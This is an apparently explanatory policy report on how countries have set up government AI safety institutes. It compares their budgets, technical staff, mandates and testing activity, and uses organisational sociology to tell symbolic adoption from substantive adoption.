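# Symbolic and substantive adoption of AI safety institutes across countries

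## What is an AI safety institute, and when is founding one more than symbolic?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies advanced AI systems and tests them for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Three years later, the usual lists include eleven countries and the European Union. The bodies on those lists vary enormously in resources, and not all of them are called AI safety institutes.

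The few companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) know far more about them than any ministry does, but they also have a financial interest in whether a model is judged safe to release. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI safety institutes as a way for governments to get their own technical expertise, free of that interest.

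*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the standard early account of what the institutes do with their expertise, treats the British, American and Japanese bodies as one cluster with three functions: research, standards and cooperation. The research was mostly empirical and involved building tests and working out how a developer could make a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. Standards work produced guidance for industry, such as an American draft of July 2024 on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. Cooperation covered agreements with companies and with other governments. All three functions involve evaluation, in which an evaluator sets a model tasks in, say, hacking or biology and records how far it gets, or tries to get around its safeguards with prompts. The results inform the research, can be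 cited in standards, and can be shared between governments.

The same study says these bodies had no regulatory powers and no general responsibility for AI policy. It argues that both absences helped, because a small expert body with few formal duties can move quickly. Critics cited in the study worried about overlap with existing standards bodies and closeness to the companies being tested. Even these three institutes differed greatly in how much work they had done. As of October 2024, only the British institute had published substantial evaluation results. The American one had detailed plans, while the Japanese one had said it would do no research and development itself and planned to draw on what others produced.

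### How a British taskforce became a model

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month it hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute at that summit, and Japan followed within months. Araujo and colleagues judge that the British process heavily influenced all three institutes.

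They also observe that the first two summits were key occasions for news about institutes. South Korea announced its plans at the summit it co-hosted in Seoul in May 2024, and CSIS expected France to do the same at the Paris summit in February 2025. Summits give ministers a deadline for having something to announce, and they can announce an institute long before it has staff.

By the AI Seoul Summit, governments were openly encouraging other countries to copy the existing safety institutes. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders backed efforts to "create or expand" safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions". The UK government described the other countries' bodies as "similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute", which it called the world's first. The spread of institutes was then used as an argument in the United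 States, which already had one. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others asked Congress to put the American institute on a legal footing, and CSIS reports that one of their reasons was that other nations were setting up their own.

Governments had plainly come to treat an institute as something a serious country has. This doesn't prove that later adopters were only copying others. They faced the same AI models at the same time, and several may have founded institutes because doing so was a good response.

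### The Seoul Statement and the Network

Ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published on 21 May 2024. The signatories were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They praised the work to create or expand public institutes, declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network, and said cooperation "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, exchanging or jointly building evaluations, and setting up common technical resources. They did not commit to a budget, a number of staff or a test by a given date, so even a sincere signatory took on no measurable obligation.

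The Network opened in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members. They included Kenya, which had not signed at Seoul, but not Germany or Italy, which had. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets four priorities: advancing and sharing research, working towards common practice in testing (including joint exercises), developing shared ways to interpret test results, and including countries at all levels of development by sharing information and tools. It describes the members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", wording that mattered because several had no institute yet. Australia, a founding member, announced its institute about a year after the launch.

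In early December 2025 the Network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety institutes" from the title. It has the same ten members, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December. The government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The members met again in Seoul in 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute, AISI, records their first joint guidance for outside evaluators, which covers choosing tests, making results comparable, and drawing out what a model can really do. For the same programme of work, the French institute wrote a paper on what evaluators should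 prioritise when time, computing power, access and expertise are limited.

### The roll

The table lists the bodies that analysts usually count as AI safety institutes, as of early December 2026. "Operating" gives the date from which a body had leadership or work under way, which is a low threshold. A dash means that no date or host is firmly established.

| Body | Announced | Operating | Host agency |
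|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute (first called AI Safety Institute) | April 2023 as a taskforce; November 2023 as an institute | By September 2023, as a taskforce | Cabinet Office, under a transfer announced in July 2026; before that, Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| US: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (first called US AI Safety Institute) | November 2023 | February 2024 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Department of Commerce |
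| Japan: AI Safety Institute | December 2023 | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| EU: AI Office | Early 2024 | May 2024 | European Commission, directorate-general for communications networks and technology |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | April 2024 | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | June 2022, as the Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority |
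| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
| France: National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | January 2025 | 2025; a forerunner programme dates from 2024 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | — | IndiaAI Mission, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
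| Australia: AI Safety Institute | November 2025 | Early 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
| Germany: AI Safety and Security Institute | 8 June 2026 (formal decision) | — | — |
| Kenya: government office in the Network | — (Network member since November 2024) | — | — |

The EU AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, so it has the regulatory powers that the first-wave bodies lacked. CFG, a Brussels think tank, argues in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* that the Office is not an AI safety institute, because the Commission added an institute's duties later to a job designed around the Act. Araujo and colleagues also set the Office apart, but they keep it in their list, partly because it acts as an institute at international meetings. That is a reasonable criterion for a list, but a body can meet it just by attending.

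The American row has changed most recently. In the autumn of 2026 the body took its third name, in line with President Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page now describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Its official host may no longer be its host in practice. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of a plan to transfer three senior officials to the White House. In November, former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The British transfer was more orderly. The government announced it in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery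 of Government changes* (2026) as part of breaking up the old host department.

Germany is the newest country on the list. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) described the institute's beginnings as "virtual" and its scope as unsettled two months after the decision. New York State launched a centre in November 2026 with a remit to test frontier systems (Daws, 2026, *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*), but the list includes only national institutes. The list also excludes the Chinese AI Safety Network, in which Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement as of 2024.

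### Names and means

A list like this doesn't distinguish symbolic adoption from substantive adoption. Adoption is symbolic when a government takes on the name and formal structure of an institution without the means to do its work, and substantive when the institution has the means and does the work. Most cases lie somewhere between the two, and an institution can move in either direction.

The idea comes from sociology. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan asked why organisations in the same field look so alike on paper when their daily work differs so much. They thought many organisations, including schools and hospitals, adopt a structure because society expects it, rather than because it helps them coordinate, which was the usual explanation. Societies hold shared beliefs about what a proper organisation contains (a personnel office, a planning unit,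 certified professionals), and an organisation with those parts gains legitimacy, which brings it money and helps it survive, whether or not the parts improve its output.

Structures that outsiders expect can get in the way of an organisation's work, and different outsiders expect incompatible things. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations respond by decoupling, which means maintaining a lasting gap between their formal structure and what they do. They keep the expected structure on display, let staff work in whatever way is practical, and avoid close inspection that would expose the gap. They also report in categories that are easy to satisfy, so a hospital counts patients treated rather than patients cured.

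Some of this fits AI safety institutes well. Outsiders can check that an institute exists, has a director and attends the Network, but they can hardly check whether it understands a model's risks. When results are hard to judge, people tend to judge an organisation by its form instead. The fit is looser for a new institute with no means, because Meyer and Rowan had in mind working organisations that shield real activity behind a conventional front, and such an institute may have little activity to shield. The gap between its form and its work then comes from a lack of activity, which money and staff could fix.

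For the same reason, "symbolic" describes a gap and is not an accusation. Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupled organisations run largely on good faith, with insiders and outsiders both assuming that everyone is doing their job. A government may found an institute sincerely and then lose an election or a budget round. Britain and Singapore gave the name to bodies already at work, but a government that starts from nothing will usually announce an institute before staffing it, so a gap in the first months is to be expected. It would be unreasonable to call Germany's institute decoupled in the year of its founding decision, though the same gap after three years would be harder to excuse.

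### Five measures of capacity

Whether an institute is symbolic or substantive depends on its capacity and how it uses that capacity. Capacity here means the money, technical staff, compute and model access, and legal mandate that let an institute do its work. A fifth measure, the tests an institute has carried out, shows whether it uses the other four. An institute can score high on some of these measures and low on others, so a single combined score would hide the most informative cases.

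Money is the easiest resource to find and to overrate. A finance ministry can release funds faster than an institute can recruit the few people who know how to test a frontier model, particularly on civil-service pay, which is why Pralle and colleagues argue for setting up the German institute as a limited company. An institute with little money can also secure developers' cooperation. The American centre gets about one-eighth of its British counterpart's yearly budget, according to figures published by ABC News, yet as early as 2024 its then director said that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on tests. Most of those developers are American, an advantage that doesn't show up in the centre's budget.

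An institute has few substitutes for technical staff, but they can test a model before release only if its developer cooperates. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, staff can test it without permission and are limited by compute instead. The American centre assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026. An institute's reputation also affects its access to some degree. Some developers told CFG that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work.

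An institute can score high on legal mandate and low on all of these other measures, or the reverse. The EU AI Office had the strongest legal powers of any body on the list in 2024, but CFG found that more than a hundred days after its launch it still had no chief scientist and no head for its AI safety unit. The British institute had no power to compel anyone, yet it was already publishing evaluations. A mandate lasts, though, while goodwill may not, so a low score on mandate can be a warning about an institute that is otherwise doing well.

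The number of tests an institute has carried out is the measure closest to what the public wants to know, but it is also the hardest to count fairly. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a minister confirmed in October 2026 that British scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models. This is good evidence that testing is under way, but little evidence of how thorough the testing is. Australia's AI Safety Institute lists several joint testing exercises to which the country contributed through the Network. Taking part in a joint test does not show that a country could run one alone, and some bodies on the roll have no staff of their own. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, so counting its published reports will understate how many tests it runs.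 Other parts of a state may also hold expertise that never appears under the institute's name, as the British research agency ARIA does with its programme on safeguarded AI, so a low score on these measures is evidence about the institute but only sometimes about its government.

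## How much money and how many technical staff does each institute have?

Britain's AI Security Institute has a yearly budget of about $80 million, eight times the American centre's $10 million. The Canadian and Australian institutes have less than the American one. Japan's institute has the smallest regular budget, but a large one-off grant could make its funding the second largest for a few years.

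The budgets of those five can be compared on a yearly basis. For the EU AI Office, South Korea and Singapore, no current figure is reliable enough to include in the comparison, but this doesn't mean that these bodies are small. Any EU figure would also need to leave out AI Act enforcement, because a headcount that included enforcers would overstate the number of people doing a safety institute's work.

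### From published sums to yearly budgets

Governments announce funding over different periods. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years and Australia gave A$29.9 million over four, according to *AI on a budget*, Dudley-Nicholson's report on an Australian Senate hearing. Those totals average C$10 million and about A$7.5 million a year. Australia's institute had only A$3.5 million in its first year, 2025–26, which leaves A$26.4 million for the other three years, or an average of A$8.8 million a year.

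Annual budget figures for the UK's AI Security Institute range from £60 million to £69 million. In October 2025, DSIT (2025), the science and technology department that then housed the institute, planned £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". In a May 2026 budget memorandum, DSIT (2026) kept the £60 million for 2026–27 and put it £9 million below the previous year's final budget. The final budget for 2025–26 was therefore £69 million, £3 million more than planned. In mid-2026, the institute's web page about its resources still gave its funding as £66 million a year.

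The £60 million is the latest figure and the best one to use, but it covers research and development, so it would exclude any office costs that the department paid centrally. The memorandum also presents its list of research budgets as background for Parliament, not as a firm commitment.

The American centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, and in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

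Japan's figure is the least certain of the five. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Cabinet Office's draft plan of 7 April for strengthening the institute, gives ¥380 million from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. A supplementary budget tops up the regular one partway through the year, so this may not be all the money the institute had, and the institute can't count on getting the same again. A committee of the Liberal Democratic Party asked for stable operating grants in December 2025, but the April draft still listed them as something to study.

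The table converts all amounts to US dollars. It converts pounds at $1.34, the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gave £120 million as $161 million in October 2026. It converts yen at ¥150 to the dollar, the round rate in the Japanese Cabinet Office's comparison, and Australian and Canadian dollars at a round 70 US cents. An error of five cents in the Australian and Canadian rates would change those two rows by about 7 per cent without changing the order of the rows. A dash means that no figure is firmly established.

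| Institute | Latest yearly budget | In US dollars | Total staff | Technical staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £60m (2026–27) | $80m | More than 200 (September 2025) | More than 100 (2025–26) | DSIT for money; Japan's Cabinet Office for total staff; AI Security Institute for technical staff |
| US | $10m (fiscal 2026) | $10m | About 30 (2024) | — | FedScoop for money; Japan's Cabinet Office for staff |
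| Canada | C$10m (one-fifth of a five-year total) | $7m | — | — | Dudley-Nicholson |
| Australia | A$7.5m (one-quarter of a four-year total that began in 2025–26) | $5.2m | — | — | Dudley-Nicholson |
| Japan | ¥380m (fiscal 2024, supplementary budget) | $2.5m | 31, including people with concurrent posts (April 2026) | — | Japan's Cabinet Office |

### Sums that are easy to mistake for a yearly budget

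Some inflated budget figures come from the host agency's accounts. NIST's $55 million for AI work covers the whole agency, but it is easily mistaken for the American centre's own budget. This mistake makes the centre's budget look more than five times as large as it is, and makes Britain's look about 1.5 times the size of the centre's when it is eight times the size.

Comparing launch money with single-year funding causes a different error. The Japanese Cabinet Office's comparison of three institutes lists Britain's "initial budget" of £100 million, or about ¥20 billion, in the same row as single-year figures for the United States and Japan (¥380 million). Each figure is labelled correctly, but the row makes Britain appear to outspend the United States by thirteen to one and Japan by more than fifty to one. Replacing the launch money with Britain's current £60 million lowers the ratios to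 eight and thirty-two.

Japan's supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 has since set aside ¥8.8 billion ($59 million at ¥150 to the dollar) to strengthen its institute, about 23 times the ¥380 million in the table. That would bring Japan's funding close to Britain's if it came every year, but the plan describes it as a one-time boost. It is meant to pay for such things as test methods for Japanese-language output, tools for checking AI agents, and preparatory work on a dedicated test facility. The institute will also use some of the money to commission AIST, a national research institute, to study robots that work alongside people.

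The Cabinet Office gives no period for spending the ¥8.8 billion, but its roadmap for the institute runs for about three years, to fiscal 2028. Spread evenly over three years, the grant would be worth nearly $20 million a year, twice the American centre's regular budget. Japan's institute would then have the second-largest budget of the five, whereas without the grant it has the smallest. The table leaves the grant out because it counts only money that an institute can expect again each year, but an estimate of what Japan can buy in 2026 should include it.

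Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, puts the American centre's funding for the year at about $15 million. That includes $5 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects at government agencies, which is half of a $10 million loan split over two years. The centre can spend the loan, so it is fair to count it as current funding, but not as a permanent rise. If the centre has to repay the loan out of a flat $10 million a year, it will have less to spend later.

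Grants to outside researchers can be counted twice, in two countries' totals. The British institute advertises more than £15 million for such grants. The Japanese Cabinet Office describes a fund of about ¥3 billion (£15 million at its own exchange rate) for research on keeping AI systems under human control, which it attributes jointly to the British and Canadian institutes. The two figures probably describe the same money, which would not pay for either institute's own testers.

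### Why the published ratios disagree

The one-eighth ratio comes from the Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November 2026. Four months earlier, Transformer reported that Britain's institute had almost six times the American centre's funding. Neither article shows its calculation, but both ratios are easy to reproduce from the published funding figures.

| British figure used | US appropriation only ($10m) | US appropriation plus half the loan ($15m) |
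|---|---|---|
| £60m, the budget for 2026–27 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| £66m, the figure on the institute's website | 8.8 | 5.9 |

An appropriation is money that Congress votes for a given year. The Associated Press ratio is consistent with dividing the current British budget by the appropriation alone. Transformer's "almost six" is consistent with dividing the older British figure by the appropriation plus the loan. Including the loan lowers the ratio from 8.0 to 5.4, and using the older British figure raises it to 5.9. The two ratios are not evidence that the American centre fell further behind the British institute between July and November.

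Eight to one is the better ratio for comparing settled funding, because it compares recurring budgets for roughly the same year. A little over five to one is closer to the ratio of what the two institutes could spend in 2026. The table's ratio of 5.9 compares a current American sum with a British one that had already lapsed.

The claim that the British institute has 16 times the Australian institute's funding comes from an opinion article, Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*. Dudley-Nicholson gives the British budget as $120 million, which must be in Australian dollars because, at 70 US cents to the Australian dollar, it converts to £63 million, between the two British figures above. Dividing A$120 million by A$7.5 million gives 16. The table's figures give a little over 15, so the claim is about right as a comparison of averages.

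The comparison is less accurate for any particular year. Britain's budget was 34 times Australia's A$3.5 million for 2025–26, but it is less than 14 times Australia's average for the remaining three years. An institute that is still hiring can't usefully spend a full year's budget, so a low first-year budget is normal, and the four-year average is a fairer guide to what the government intended.

### What the extra £120 million adds

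These ratios exclude new British funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) confirmed that the Budget four days later included this sum.

Neither the Treasury's entry for the institute nor Koopman's report gives the number of years that the £120 million covers, so the yearly amount is unclear. The figure is probably a total, because the same Treasury announcement gives £10 million "per year" for work on AI and jobs but doesn't use that phrase for the institute's money. If so, it would add 50% to the £240 million that DSIT had planned for the four years to 2029–30.

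Comparisons depend heavily on how many years the money covers. If the government spreads it over the three years from 2027–28 to 2029–30, the last year of DSIT's published plan, the institute will have £100 million ($134 million) a year, more than thirteen times the American appropriation. If the government spends it all in one year on top of the existing budget, the institute will have £180 million that year, or 24 times the American appropriation. Until the government publishes a yearly breakdown, £60 million is the only firm annual figure, and it probably understates what the institute will have from 2027.

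The Budget package is also easy to mistake for the institute's own budget. Koopman counts more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, of which the institute gets about a sixth. Another £165 million is for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £40 million for a new unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Some of this work overlaps with the institute's subject, and it belongs in an account of the British state's capacity, but it doesn't pay for testers at the institute.

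### Counting the people

Only the UK institute has a firm figure for technical staff. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 and the institute's website both put it at over 100. In September 2025, the Japanese Cabinet Office counted more than 200 staff in total at the UK institute, including 90 experts. If "experts" and "technical staff" mean roughly the same people, about half of the institute does technical work. The others work on policy, operations and strategy.

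The American centre had about 30 people in 2024, according to the Cabinet Office. The number may have changed a good deal since then. The Associated Press reported departures in November 2026, along with the lack of a permanent director. Transformer says the British institute has more than three times the centre's staff, which can be read in two ways. If it compares total staff, the centre could have had up to about 65 people in July 2026, about twice the 2024 figure. If it compares the 100 British technical staff with the centre's total staff, the centre still had about 30. The wording favours the first reading, but the second fits the 2024 figure, which is the only dated headcount.

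Headcount also doesn't measure how skilled the staff are. Transformer describes the centre as widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on models at OpenAI. A few people that skilled can design a test that a much larger team of generalists could not. But they have limited time to run it, and losing one person hurts a small team more.

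Japan's figure of 31 needs the most careful handling because it includes people who also hold a job at the host agency, IPA, or at RIKEN, a national research institute. The Cabinet Office doesn't separate them from the full-time staff, so the institute has the equivalent of fewer than 31 full-time staff, by an unknown amount. The 2026 overview from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists the institute's executive director, Akiko Murakami, as also being a current executive at the insurance group Sompo. The same overview lists 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations as participants in the institute, which widen its contacts, but their employees are not its staff.

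Not all new staff will be technical either. In February 2026 the Japanese government began asking ministries to lend the institute staff for a year or two to fill 13 posts. Three are for planning, accounts, contracts and personnel, and one is for dealing with foreign institutes. Five are for work on guidelines, data quality and certification in fields such as health care and robotics, three are for AI security and national security, and one is for surveying how people use AI. These jobs are useful in a young institute, and under the plan it is hiring researchers and engineers separately, but filling the 13 posts would do little to increase its ability to test models.

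Dividing each institute's money by its staff gives a rough check on the figures. The British institute has about $400,000 per staff member, and the American centre has about $330,000, based on its 2024 headcount. These amounts are close enough to suggest that Britain has mainly built a bigger institute of the same kind, although the dates don't match exactly. Japan's ¥380 million is about $80,000 per staff member, which would leave little for anything but salaries. The figure may be low because other bodies pay some of the staff on concurrent posts, or because the institute had money beyond the supplementary budget.

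In April, the Cabinet Office judged that Japan's institute lacked the research resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, and that it had mostly produced guides for companies. It blamed a shortage of people and money. The Cabinet Office was arguing for more of both, so it had a reason to stress the shortfall. But governments seldom describe their own institutes so unfavourably, and the figures fit the description.

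Civil-service pay has made it hard to hire technical staff in both the United States and Japan. At a House hearing in July 2026, reported by FedScoop, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in private companies. He wanted an organisation that could attract them for limited "tours of duty". The Japanese party committee had already asked for the institute to be allowed to pay its experts more than civil servants.

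### How wide the gap is

Other countries use the British institute as a benchmark. Japan's prime minister asked in December 2025 for a staff of 200, to match Britain's. The *Pearls and Irritations* article proposes A$100 million (about $70 million) a year for Australia's institute. In Washington, Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put the American centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million. These are advocates' figures, and none is based on a published costing of the work, but all three are close to the British institute's staff or budget.

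Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, defended the institute's funding at the Senate hearing that Dudley-Nicholson covered, after the independent senator David Pocock pressed him on how modest it was. Ayres said the institute had received substantial investment and would get stronger over time. He also said it would advise, not regulate, and would sit inside a department as the British and Canadian institutes do. His first answer is reasonable for a body in its first year. His second doesn't explain the funding gap, because the British institute cost fifteen times as much even though it also sat inside a department and had no regulatory powers.

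In the table, Canada's institute has the median budget, $7 million a year. Britain's budget is between 11 and 12 times as large as Canada's and 32 times as large as Japan's, which is the smallest. Britain's budget makes up about three-quarters of the five institutes' total.

Some of the choices behind the table affect those ratios more than others. Adding the American loan leaves both ratios unchanged, because Canada remains the median and Japan the smallest. Spreading Japan's ¥8.8 billion over three years makes the American centre the median and Australia's institute the smallest, and Britain's lead falls to 8 times the median and 15 times the smallest. Spreading Britain's extra £120 million over three years, with Japan's grant left out, raises the lead to 19 times the median and 53 times the smallest. Britain comes first in every version, and would even if Japan spent its whole grant in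 a single year.

The figures give only a minimum for Britain's lead in technical staff. Britain has more than 100. Japan has at most 31, which is its entire staff, and the American centre had about 30 people of all kinds in 2024. Britain therefore has at least three times as many technical staff as Japan, and probably a good deal more, because Japan's total includes administrators and part-timers. Britain also had at least three times as many as the United States on the 2024 figure, but the ratio could be as low as three to two if the American centre has since doubled in size and hired only technical people. Without headcounts for Canada and Australia, there is no median to compare with. At the British institute's spending per head, Australia's A$3.5 million for 2025–26 would have paid for only about six people.

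## What stands behind institutes that have no separate budget or staff?

Germany, France, India and Kenya are missing from the budget table because none of them has an institute with a firmly established budget or headcount. In Germany and France, staff of older agencies do the work. In India, universities do much of it with government grants. Kenya is a member of the Network, but there is no good evidence that it has an institute.

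### Germany

The National Security Council, a body of ministers and security officials that Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to found the institute. According to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the institute is meant to pool the state's capacity to analyse what advanced models can do and to work with institutes abroad. The government had reason to want both after Anthropic delayed releasing its model Mythos earlier in the year, warning that it could find weaknesses in operating systems. Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* notes that the German government initially got no access to the model.

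Two existing agencies form what the German government calls the "virtual" nucleus of its institute. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, handles safety more broadly. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) reports that the agencies are examining leading models for hacking ability and, increasingly, for signs that people could lose control of them. A ministry spokesperson reportedly confirmed in early August that the nucleus was already at work, some weeks before the formal announcement on 31 August.

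The digital and interior ministries set up the institute jointly and share responsibility for it. The industry association Bitkom had wanted one ministry clearly in the lead, preferably the digital ministry, so that the institute could decide quickly. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026) also asked for a legal exemption from federal pay limits. The economics ministry may be paying for some of the work, because a government answer published by the Bundestag places BNetzA's funding in chapter 0918 of the federal budget, which belongs to that ministry.

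Germany's AI safety institute has no known budget of its own. Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) reports that the launch announcement did not state a budget or a number of posts, and that the two ministries had not answered a question about them. Eight weeks later, on 27 October, the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) summarised a government answer that there were no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, and that it would grow step by step. The two agencies are presumably covering the costs themselves for now.

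The institute's scope is also open, including which models it will examine. Pralle and colleagues read the Council's decision as mainly about cybersecurity, but the nucleus already covers more than that, and the digital ministry has promised a second phase covering more subjects with more capacity. Bitkom wants the institute to study only the largest threats from frontier models. Wählisch (2026) reports in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that researchers at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, want it to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in workplaces and hospitals too. Pralle and colleagues would include specialised models, such as genome-trained models that might help someone design a pathogen.

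The legal form matters mostly for hiring and spending. Pralle and colleagues have in mind the model of SPRIND, a federally owned company that funds high-risk inventions. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself to pay people more than comparable federal employees when there are compelling reasons. It also lets SPRIND carry 30 per cent of its yearly federal money into later years and move it between projects. An ordinary state-owned company would not have these freedoms, so the government would have to pass a similar law as well as register a company. In July the government said it could not yet give details of the legal structure.

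Location is the least important of the open questions, though it has attracted the most lobbying. The institute's first phase is in Berlin. Munich, Darmstadt, Dresden and Saarbrücken all had backers, and the state of Saarland offered to cover the institute's rent for a time. The site of the second phase is undecided.

No model test published under the institute's name is known so far, which is unremarkable about three months after the launch.

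### France

France's INESIA is a federation of existing bodies with no new legal entity of its own. Its members are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national metrology and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms. Their employees do the work, and their budgets appear to pay for most of it, since no separate budget for INESIA is firmly established.

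The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, hosts INESIA. The Secretariat can give orders to ANSSI, which is part of the Secretariat, but Inria and LNE have their own management and supervising ministries, so it has to win their cooperation. This arrangement costs little and can be set up quickly, but it leaves the institute weak if a member assigns its best people to other work.

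Some of the cooperation began before INESIA existed. CFG reported that Inria and LNE had started an AI evaluation centre by July 2024. The centre was meant to develop new tests, provide the infrastructure for running them and hold a recurring evaluation campaign. CFG could not establish how much money it had. INESIA's clearest contribution to the Network so far is its paper on testing with limited resources, which is relevant to its own position as a coordinator without a laboratory.

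### India

The IndiaAI Safety Institute has a hub-and-spoke design. The hub is the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the electronics and information-technology ministry, and the spokes are universities and other research organisations, whose work the Mission funds through grants. The grant programme was already running when the minister announced the institute. By October 2024, about three months before the announcement, the Mission had chosen its first eight projects, which covered subjects such as reducing bias and making a trained model forget particular data.

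The ministry can choose the grant topics and recipients, but it has much less control after that. A university group with a grant to study bias has committed to that research, so the ministry can't move it to a new frontier model the week the model comes out, as the head of the British institute could do with a testing team. Grants are a sensible way to build a research field, and some projects may produce tools that testers everywhere can use, but they are poorly suited to getting a quick answer about a particular model. There is no well-established case of the Indian institute publishing such an answer.

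### Kenya

Kenya's membership of the Network doesn't show that it has an institute, because the Network also admits government offices. Even so, people often infer from its membership that it has one. Wählisch, for example, lists Kenya among the places that have established AI safety institutes, but his list consists of the Network's ten members plus India.

Kenya is a member of the Network, but there is no good evidence of a Kenyan institute in law, in the national budget or through named staff. A government office takes part in the Network, and its ministry presumably funds and directs it. No known Kenyan publication reports the country's own tests of a frontier model, as distinct from its part in the Network's joint work.

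### Four readings of a thin institute

When an institute has no budget line or staff list, the government may have adopted the name for an outside audience, such as summit guests or foreign investors, or it may be at an early stage of building a full institute. The institute may also be a coordinator, meant to direct capacity that other agencies already have, or a deliberate specialist that does one thing well and relies on partners for the rest.

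These readings lead to different expectations about what should be visible two or three years after the founding.

| Reading | Job advertisements | Own budget line | Published tests | Specialised outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audience | None, or only for liaison and events | None, or a token sum that stays flat | None of its own | Speeches and general principles |
| Early stage | Technical posts within about a year, then more | By the second or third budget | First tests by the third year, perhaps simple ones | Few as yet |
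| Coordinator | Few of its own, but member agencies advertise AI posts | None, or enough for a secretariat | Some, often under the members' names | Whatever the members already do well |
| Specialist | A few narrow technical posts | Small and stable | Few general tests | Methods, data or tools in one field that other institutes use |

Job advertisements and budget lines are the easiest things to check, but they do little to distinguish an institute that coordinates other agencies from a name adopted for show, because both can go for years without hiring anyone or appearing in a budget. The member agencies' work does distinguish them, but finding it means searching under names other than the institute's. An early-stage institute is just as hard to tell from an empty one in its first year, and the difference can only be seen by waiting.

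Published tests are better evidence, but a body inside a defence secretariat or a cybersecurity office may test models and keep the results classified. A lack of publications is therefore weaker evidence of inactivity in France and Germany than in India, whose grants go largely to universities. Even a secretive institute has to recruit, though. If a host agency has published no tests and advertises no AI posts after three years, it would be hard to defend as a coordinator.

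The readings can also be true of the same institute at different times. A government can announce an institute for the sake of a summit, run it as a coordinator for two years and then fund it properly.

### Is there real expertise in the host agencies?

The best argument against calling these institutes symbolic is that their hosts may have skilled people who would not appear in any institute's accounts. A country with a good cybersecurity office has less need to build a second one under a new name. Meyer and Rowan described decoupled organisations whose structure was more impressive than the reality behind it. An institute with no separate budget or staff might be the reverse, with competent agencies behind an unimpressive structure.

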